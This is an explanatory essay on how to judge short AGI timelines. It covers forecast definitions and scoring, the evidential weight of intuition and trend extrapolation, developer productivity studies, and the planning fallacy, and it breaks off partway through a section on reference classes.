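# Intuition and Trend Extrapolation as Evidence for Short AGI Timelines

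## What a claim about AGI timelines says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive. People with "short timelines" think AGI will probably arrive within about five years, which in December 2026 means by about the end of 2031. Many AI researchers expect it to take decades, and some doubt that present methods can produce it. Most people who expect AGI soon either judge by feel from the speed of recent progress or fit a curve to past measurements, such as test scores or the length of task a model can finish, and read off the date at which the curve reaches human level.

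In December 2024, Kaj Sotala asked members of LessWrong, an online forum where many people expect AGI soon, for the strongest arguments for very short timelines. Sotala complained that people usually gave one of three arguments: they had thought about it a lot but would not explain their reasoning, people at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe in short timelines, or the idea "feels intuitive based on the progress we've made so far". OpenAI had just announced its o3 model, and Sotala found that most of the excited comments about it relied on the third argument. Researchers elsewhere seemed much less convinced. In a poll of 138 researchers at a 2024 machine-learning workshop, 16.6% expected AGI within five years and 37% expected it to take twenty or more.

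Some of the replies supported the complaint. One commenter had argued for AGI around 2027 for several years and admitted to withholding the full reasons in public. Another put the chance of AGI before 2030 at basically 100%, citing a long list of encouraging signs. The forecaster Eli Lifland, by contrast, gave Sotala an argument whose steps a critic could assess one at a time. Lifland's endpoint was AI that makes algorithmic progress in AI research go about five times faster than it would without any AI built after 2024. Lifland then extrapolated past trends on RE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) covering the engineering side of AI research, and gave roughly even odds that models would reach its ceiling by the end of 2025. To reach the endpoint, Lifland said, such models would still have to handle longer tasks, tasks with poorer feedback, and larger bodies of code, and be much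 cheaper or faster than people. Lifland thought AI could plausibly meet these requirements by the end of 2028.

Lifland called crossing the gaps the most important part of the argument and also a very uncertain one. Someone with different intuitions could expect it to take much longer, and the data would be far from refuting them. The argument therefore still depends on judgment, but only in one identifiable step, and the RE-Bench prediction could be checked within about a year.

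### A milestone and a spread of dates

A complete timeline forecast includes a definition of the milestone and a probability distribution over the dates on which it might arrive. "AGI by 2030" includes neither, so it could mean a 30% chance or a 95% chance of any of many different milestones.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a forecast by Lifland, a member of this small forecasting group, of when AI will fully automate an AI company's coding. Lifland gave this a 10% chance of happening by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. (The group has since moved to much earlier dates.) The median forecast is the date before which the forecaster puts half of the probability, in this case the middle of 2032. The distribution is very lopsided, with the median only five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date, because a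 milestone that has not yet happened cannot come earlier than now but can come almost arbitrarily late.

In a lopsided distribution, the median and the most likely year differ, and people quote both as "the" forecast. The same group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, took its title from the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028. A reader who took the title for a median would have been off by a year and missed the large share of probability that Kokotajlo left for later dates.

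### How the definition moves the date

A change in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at top AI venues, the median forecast for when AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than humans was 2047. The median for when AI could automate every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, even though occupations are bundles of tasks, as *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out. The respondents may have pictured a world in which humans keep a few jobs that machines could do, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought about the question much.

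The AI Futures Project uses milestones inside AI companies because it expects AI to speed up its own development. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. A company could prefer the AI in both cases and still get real value from its human staff, so these definitions set a lower bar than the group's December 2025 wording, in which the Automated Coder replaces the whole coding staff and the Superhuman AI Researcher makes human researchers obsolete.

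The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), asks about a broader milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines LEAP's AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. An AI company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher on its own servers while LEAP's AGI was still some way off, because its systems fell short in one occupation, cost too much to run or were not for sale.

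The two groups' dates therefore differ partly because the groups are forecasting different things. But they also disagree, as forecasts for more similar milestones show. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the spring, the median LEAP expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Commercial release and a price cap cannot plausibly account for a gap that size.

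Such assumptions are easily dropped when a forecast is repeated. LEAP asks its panelists for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year this will happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, which together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Interpolating between the 2050 median and the experts' 75% mark of 2065 puts the date for even odds without the assumption at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments stopped the largest training runs next spring, a missed date would therefore not count against the November forecast. The group acknowledges that it had not been clear about this condition before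 August, and that some of its forecasters had assumed one thing while its supplementary material implied another.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, uses a third definition. Its "general AI" must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a human questioner tries to expose it as a machine. It must also have expertise across many fields and, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. 80,000 Hours finds this definition both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the car requirement could delay the predicted date for reasons that have little to do with office work or science. It is too loose because it doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote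 jobs.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better.

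Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and another gives 20%. If no AGI arrives by then, the first gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the second 0.04, where lower is better. If it does arrive, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.64. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25. A person who believes the chance is b but states p expects a score of (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest when p equals b, so exaggerating worsens the expected score.

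A single outcome is weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is, though. If AGI arrives in 2027, the person who said 20% may still be perfectly calibrated, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Showing that they are poorly calibrated takes dozens of resolved questions, and AGI arrives at most once. AGI forecasts also resolve late. Nobody can score a median of 2050 before 2050, and even a forecast for 2027 resolves only after people have made the decisions it was meant to inform.

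Before its date arrives, an AGI forecast has to be tested through nearer-term predictions. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction checkable. It puts the chance at around 6% and gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but says the prediction should have been more precise and accompanied by interim predictions. The AI Futures Project made roughly this kind of forecast in *AI 2027*, a detailed story with dates. In August 2026 the group compared the story with events and estimated that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the story's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027; at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, it would arrive in early 2028.

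A stand-in question helps settle a dispute over timelines only to the extent that the two sides expect different answers to it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks, so benchmark results are relevant to the dispute. But someone can expect both rapid gains and long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a wait of several decades, so high scores cannot decide between them. Skill at short-term forecasting may also not carry over to AGI timelines. Superforecasters earn the name on political and economic questions that resolve within months or a few years, and 80,000 Hours doubts that this is much evidence of skill at long-range forecasts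 of something without precedent.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, shows why a stand-in needs a probability and a definition. *The State of AI Report 2026* grades the previous year's predictions, which few commentators do. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a running tally of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. But the predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties. One of the nine new predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI, so whoever grades it in the autumn of 2027 will have to choose a definition after seeing what happened.

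### How far evidence should move a forecast

Since the date itself cannot be scored in time, the practical question is how far a given piece of evidence should move a forecast now. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

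Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't has a likelihood ratio of 2, and it raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 4, and reaching 80% would take 16. Evidence that is half as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 lowers the 20% to 11%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 20%, however vivid it is. People who agree on the ratio can still end far apart if they start far apart. For someone who starts at 5%, a ratio of 2 raises the probability to less than 10%.

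The formula can be applied to Sotala's three reasons. For the feeling that AGI is close, the ratio is near 1 if nearly as many people would have that feeling, after the same few years of progress, in a world where AGI was still thirty years off. The beliefs of company staff are harder to weigh. 80,000 Hours says the leaders of AI companies have the best view of unreleased systems and have been among the most right about recent progress, even if too optimistic. It also notes that people who run such companies are likely to be believers already and gain from saying so. Their access to unreleased systems raises the ratio, while the selection and incentives lower it.

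One can't simply multiply the three likelihood ratios, because the three sources aren't independent. If they were, and each had a ratio of 2, together they would raise a 20% forecast to 67%. But the commenter who has thought about the subject a lot, the employee and the person with the intuition have all been watching the same models improve, so much of their apparent agreement is one piece of evidence counted three times.

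### Forecasts as of late 2026

The most recent large change came on November 10, 2026, when the AI Futures Project published an update in which every contributor forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. Their main reason was a new estimate by the research organization METR of how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. Lifland's median had been around 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought the shift was in the right direction but somewhat too large. His *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 slightly under 50%. LEAP's panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, so their dates do not reflect the METR estimate.

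Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI has moved both earlier and later. In 2020 it was about fifty years away. On the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2030 in early 2025, 2033 in February 2026, and November 2030 in the latest figures, from the second half of 2026. The range between the forecasters' 25% and 75% marks includes all the medians since 2025.

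| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
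| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same as for the LEAP experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
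| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | AI that passes an adversarial Turing test, with broad expertise and robotic skill | Median November 2030 (25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036) |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | "2027", with no probability |

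## When an intuition about AGI counts as evidence

An intuition is a judgment that a person reaches without being able to state the steps. Some intuitions are very accurate and others are worthless, and the two can feel the same to the person who has them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* explains how to tell them apart. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well under pressure without comparing options. The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

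Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a situation calls up an answer from memory. This requires a regular environment, where the same cues tend to go with the same outcomes, and long practice there with quick, clear feedback. Felt confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on whether the available information is consistent, not on how good it is.

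A chess master meets both conditions. The rules never change, every game ends in a clear result, and after about ten years of serious play a strong player can recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at a glance. A stock picker gets plenty of practice but works in an irregular environment, because if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid up the price. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein think that such uneven expertise is the norm, and that professionals have trouble recognizing the limits of their own.

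An AI researcher who guesses what the next model will be able to do partly meets both conditions. New models arrive several times a year and usually improve on the old ones in familiar ways, and the researcher soon learns whether a guess was right. But the researcher gets dozens of rounds of feedback, while a chess player gets thousands, and a new training method can break the pattern. Researchers who don't write their guesses down beforehand also lose much of the benefit of this feedback, since people easily misremember having expected what happened.

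When the same researcher guesses the date of AGI, the practice condition fails because AGI has never arrived. There may be signs that reliably come before it, but nobody can have learned them from experience. Kahneman and Klein also trace much professional overconfidence to people who get good feedback on short-term judgments and carry that confidence over to long-term ones. Skill at guessing the next model would carry over to AGI if AGI were a few more steps of the same kind, but people with short and long timelines disagree about whether it is.

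### The reasoning behind the feeling

People often explain their sense that AGI is close by pointing to how startling recent progress has been. *Some Intuitions Around Short AI Timelines Based on Recent Progress* (Aaron, 2023) made this argument soon after the release of GPT-4. Its premises are that the previous fifteen months had been exceptional, that more talent and money would go into AI in every later year, and that AI would need only a few more such years to do about 99% of human cognitive tasks. Aaron guessed this would take 3 to 12 years (2026 to 2035). The conclusion depends on the last premise, which a list of recent advances can't establish because it is about how much progress is still needed. A commenter replied that the post showed short timelines to be possible but gave no strong evidence that they were probable.

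Aaron also considered one piece of evidence at a time by imagining visits to unfamiliar planets. On one planet, AI scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had risen from 32% to 86% in four years, and experts were predicted to score about 90%. Aaron inferred that AI there would outperform experts on most academic tasks within months or years, but later corrected this because a score above 90% is closer to a sign of expert-level knowledge. Kahneman and Klein call this mistake attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, when told that a student read fluently at age four, most people guess a grade average about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only weakly related.

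*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who doubts that AGI is near, and Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who then gave superhuman AI a 50–60% chance of arriving by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen complains that when AI makes surprising progress, people revise their view of the AI but not of the task. Fluent conversation once seemed to require general intelligence. When language models managed it, he argues, people rightly concluded that the models were more general than expected, but they should also have concluded that conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Fluent chatbots are then more probable in a world where AGI is far off, so they are weaker evidence that AGI is near than they first seemed. Demski agreed with something like this, since he had expected such fluency to come with much more understanding.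 But he also took seriously the possibility that current models are like the first airplanes and the missing abilities will follow.

Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence for progress to stop right around human level. By Demski's rough grading, models had climbed from elementary-school writing in 2018 to graduate-school level in 2024. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learned mostly from human writing, so a halt near human level would be no coincidence. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated and revised it to rely on newer training methods, which reward a model for answers that a program can check. Those methods are limited by what people can test, which may be far above what they can do themselves.

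Other people believe that a known set of ideas is enough for AGI and only needs to be built. If they were right, their confidence would be excellent evidence, like that of an engineer with a sound bridge design. But outsiders can't check a private design, and its owner can't be sure it works before building it. Benson-Tilsen, who admits to having seen a limited and filtered sample of such ideas, doesn't think that ideas known to be sufficient are widespread.

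Some people name a single missing piece, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through self-play, by playing against copies of itself, but the self-play of human children is much richer, and a useful version of an idea may not be its most powerful version. Demski described a more specific route. AI research has had more ideas than people to build them, and graduate students can take thirty years to carry out one professor's vision. If AI tools cut that to weeks, researchers could try every existing idea and combine the good ones. Demski gave this about a 30% chance of producing strongly superhuman AI within a few more years.

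People with the "no blockers" intuition think researchers have removed the obstacles that once separated current systems from AGI, so AGI could arrive at any time. The intuition doesn't depend on having a method for building AGI. Benson-Tilsen objected that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing is stopping it. Someone has to design it to hold weight, and a person who doesn't know what a working AGI requires can't list everything that is missing. Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, pointed out that things that grow do tend to succeed unless something stops them, and that animal breeders get results while knowing little about how their animals work inside. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already refined, while AI developers have no such stock.

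A variant of the argument is that so many people are trying to build AGI that someone will find a way. This is a fair reason to expect AGI eventually, but it relies on discoveries that people have yet to make, so it can't also show that the necessary understanding already exists. At the debate, an attendee warned that after every known shortcoming of language models there would be another that nobody had noticed. Demski replied that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like. Each attempt takes time, though, so this reply is a better reason to expect AGI eventually than to expect it by 2030.

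Benson-Tilsen's case for long timelines also rests on an intuition, the assumption that general intelligence needs several deep ideas of the kind that most researchers never have and a lucky one has once. Since nothing strongly suggests that current systems contain them all, Benson-Tilsen spreads the probability of AGI's arrival over many decades. Demski objected that the same reasoning would make bridges seem far off even while people were building them, and that people tend to redefine "creativity" as whatever AI can't do yet. Nobody has had feedback on how many ideas AGI takes, so this intuition fails Kahneman and Klein's test, as does the feeling that AGI is near.

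Having to lay out the steps lowered Demski's probability of superhuman AI before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. Demski concluded that it would arrive that early only if one or two new training methods were enough to produce AI capable of major research innovation, or if scaling alone produced such AI before the money for scaling ran out around 2028.

### Intuitions that summarize real evidence

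People who can't state their reasons may still have good ones. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found a set of cues. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, which then went into a training program.

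Both sides of the timelines dispute use this defense. Aaron found that the detailed forecasting models of 2023 couldn't easily account for what current systems could do, and preferred relying on a vague impression of those abilities to ignoring them. Benson-Tilsen argues that people constantly rely on judgments they couldn't turn into a bet, and are mostly right to. But blood tests soon showed whether the nurses were right, so the researchers knew there was a skill to explain before they looked for the cues. Nobody can check an intuition about AGI's arrival that way. We can still ask the person who has it for the observations behind it and for predictions that would fail if it were wrong.

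Benson-Tilsen asked Demski, "What do you think you see?" Demski found the question unproductive because it seemed to express little besides disbelief, but answered it anyway. Demski saw a long trend of accelerating progress, computers one can talk to like people, and AI that had moved beyond systems built for one purpose. Benson-Tilsen had already weighed all of this public knowledge, so the answer gave no new reason to change position. Asked in turn for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen disliked the request but named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. AI has advanced a great deal in mathematics and science since then, so those predictions are already being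 tested.

### How far people can trust what they feel AI does for them

If people have tacit knowledge of how close AGI is, much of it presumably comes from working with AI every day. METR tested whether that experience gives people an accurate sense of how the tools affect their work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large, mature projects it used. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

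The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts who saw the study design made no more accurate predictions.

| Forecast, impression or measurement | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
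| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured, February–June 2025 | 19% longer (interval: 2% to 39% longer) |
| Measured from August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter (interval: 38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter (interval: 15% shorter to 9% longer) |

The same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest an explanation: programmers learn how long each task took, but they don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they get no feedback on the difference AI makes. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed.

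The slowdown itself doesn't generalize far. The study had only 16 developers, who knew their projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools have also improved. METR (2026) began a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and the returning developers appeared to be faster with AI. METR calls the result unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and others declined to take part. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the acceleration from recent models as material.

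Developers' forecasts in the later study were somewhat informative. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% over the whole sample. A feeling that AI helps is therefore some evidence that it does. But developers in the first trial reported a speedup while AI was slowing them down, so the feeling alone can't show that a speedup exists or how large it is.

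Self-reported speedups have since grown much larger. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them about three times as fast. That would mean 67% less time per task, compared with the 18% measured for returning developers a few months earlier. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question, partly because AI makes it easy to do quick jobs that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating.

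These are weak grounds for a precise number. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and asking people how productive they would be without AI could produce the same error as in the trial. METR nevertheless finds the average answers plausible. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, avoided self-reports by starting from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, but others at METR disagree.

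### One question, two answers

Intuitions about AGI dates also depend on how people are asked. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the median date for AI that beats humans at every task. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the gap was also more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They don't know what explains it, but the two questions differed in other ways. The tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed others about particular jobs, including one that asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

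Asking about the same event in two ways gives a cleaner comparison. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI that beats humans at every task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away, so the format alone doubled the forecast. Even the longer forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so opinion really had moved after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

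The format effect suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and made one up when asked. Kahneman and Klein report a similar effect in which people who first consider whether the average German car costs more than $100,000 then give much higher price estimates than people who first consider $30,000. An intuitive AGI date can depend as much on the question asked as on the person's expertise.

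### Many people with the same intuition

Demski wanted the debate partly out of worry about where these forecasts come from. Demski's median for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. The same can happen to anyone who learns about AI mainly from other people's opinions.

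Suppose each of n people makes an error of the same typical size, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their opinions is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people count as about two. Aaron cited a Twitter poll by the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which 61% of 270,000 respondents expected superintelligent AI within ten years. A commenter objected that Fridman's followers don't represent the public, and Aaron answered that the size of the poll should count for a lot. But even if the correlation were only 0.01, those 270,000 people would count as no more than a hundred. The size of the 2023 researcher survey has the same limit. It gave Grace and colleagues a precise estimate of what the average researcher thought, but it didn't show that researchers agreed with one another, and it can't correct a mistake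 that most of them share.

Opinions become correlated when people read the same posts, watch the same model releases and defer to one another. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) describes how deference leads to information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and so make it look better supported to the next person. Benson-Tilsen notes that people who expect AGI soon give a wide variety of reasons. This could mean that the conclusion is right for many reasons, or that people reach the conclusion, perhaps from one another, before they find reasons for it.

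An intuition that shifts with each conversation is also noisier. Kahneman and Klein call inconsistency a major weakness of informal judgment. In 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, simple formulas did better than professionals in 63 and about as well in 65, and much of their advantage came from giving the same answer to the same facts. Fitting a curve to AI progress is similarly consistent. But a good formula needs many similar past cases and stable conditions, and a forecaster of AGI may have neither.

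Staff at AI companies see unreleased models, but there are reasons to discount their timelines. They are likely to have believed in AGI before they joined, and they gain from hype. Aaron adds that they work in an insular environment focused on AGI and want their work to matter.

Not all the incentives favor short timelines, however. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a thousandfold increase in training computation, which it thought possible within five years, "feels to many of us" as though it could bring human-level performance on most tasks. Yet it stated a probability of only "greater than 10%" within a decade. Aaron thought the low figure was public relations, meant to avoid sounding strange or overconfident, and that the rest of the passage implied something more like 50%.

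Early access is most useful for judging the next model, which insiders may see months before the public. Insiders also get feedback on their predictions about the next model, but they have no more practice than anyone else at predicting the date of AGI. Their access should therefore count for more in a forecast of next year's models than in a forecast for the 2030s.

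## Inside view and outside view

An AI company employee who forecasts AGI from knowledge of unreleased models is taking the inside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) contrasts this with the outside view. People taking the inside view of a project look at its particulars, such as the plan and the likely obstacles, and imagine how it will unfold. People taking the outside view ignore most of those details and forecast from statistics on how a class of similar past cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that the inside view leads to overly optimistic forecasts because people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

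Their paper includes a story from Kahneman's experience, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces. In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel that had spent about a year writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. Each member wrote down how many months the team would need to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that the rest had all taken between seven and ten years. He could think of no advantage this team had over the others, and thought its resources and potential were slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. The expert had known all this when he wrote down his estimate,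 but he hadn't connected it to this project.

### The planning fallacy

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, phoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the records ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their own best estimate, and fewer than half met even their estimate for the case where everything went as badly as possible.

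The estimates were still informative, since students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. Multiplying every estimate by about 1.6 would have removed the average error without changing this correlation, but a forecaster could only have learned the multiplier from earlier students' results. The best forecast would therefore have combined each student's own estimate (the inside view) with those results (the outside view).

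In another of their experiments, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment. The control group predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, but this didn't help. A third group also described how this assignment could end up following their usual pattern, and they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. The outside view removed the third group's bias, so they guessed too late as often as too early, but their individual errors were still about two days, as large as in the other groups.

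Buehler and colleagues also asked other people to predict when the students would finish. These observers paid more attention to past performance and predicted dates that were too late. An AI company's leaders are like the students when they predict when their own company will succeed, so the planning fallacy is a reason to expect later dates than they give. Outsiders, like the observers, may predict dates that are too late.

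Project planners have turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner collects a sample of similar projects, works out the spread of their costs or durations, and compares the new project with that spread, according to *Planning for the planning fallacy*. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use the procedure alongside traditional methods. In *Planning Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AGI to be extremely dangerous, tells readers to accept the resulting forecast even when it seems to ignore everything special about their project, but he limits this advice to projects broadly similar to past ones.

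### Why the distinction blurs for AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) argues that the outside view would be much more useful for understanding an AGI takeoff, the rapid change that may follow AGI's arrival, if there had been many takeoffs to study. It begins with a remark that forecasters must use the outside view because no one has ever seen a takeoff, which Kokotajlo thought was exactly backwards.

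Kokotajlo listed what people meant by "outside view". Some used reference classes, but others extrapolated a trend, averaged several methods, deferred to a large group such as survey respondents or investors, or adjusted a forecast by gut feeling to correct for a bias they suspected in themselves. Some only meant that AGI sounded like science fiction. People used "inside view" just as loosely, to mean a detailed causal model, a hunch from imagining the future vividly, or deference to a few trusted people. One well-known forecasting model appeared on both lists. Kokotajlo estimated that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and that the rest credited other methods with a reputation for accuracy that only reference class forecasting had earned. Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using both terms and name the method they mean.

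A reviewer objected that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgments. Another commenter thought the lists did have something in common, since outside-view arguments rely on patterns and inside-view arguments on mechanisms. Kokotajlo agreed that asking people what they mean would be a sensible milder rule, but he stood by his original one.

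Trend extrapolation, the other main basis for short timelines, appears on both of Kokotajlo's lists. Fitting a line to past measurements requires no theory of how AI works, so it resembles the outside view. But someone has to choose which line to fit, and people usually justify that choice with claims about what drives AI progress.

### Rival reference classes

People who use "outside view" to mean reference classes still disagree about which class AGI belongs to. Some skeptics group today's forecasts with the many failed predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s. That record is evidence of how much to trust forecasters, but it is only weak evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

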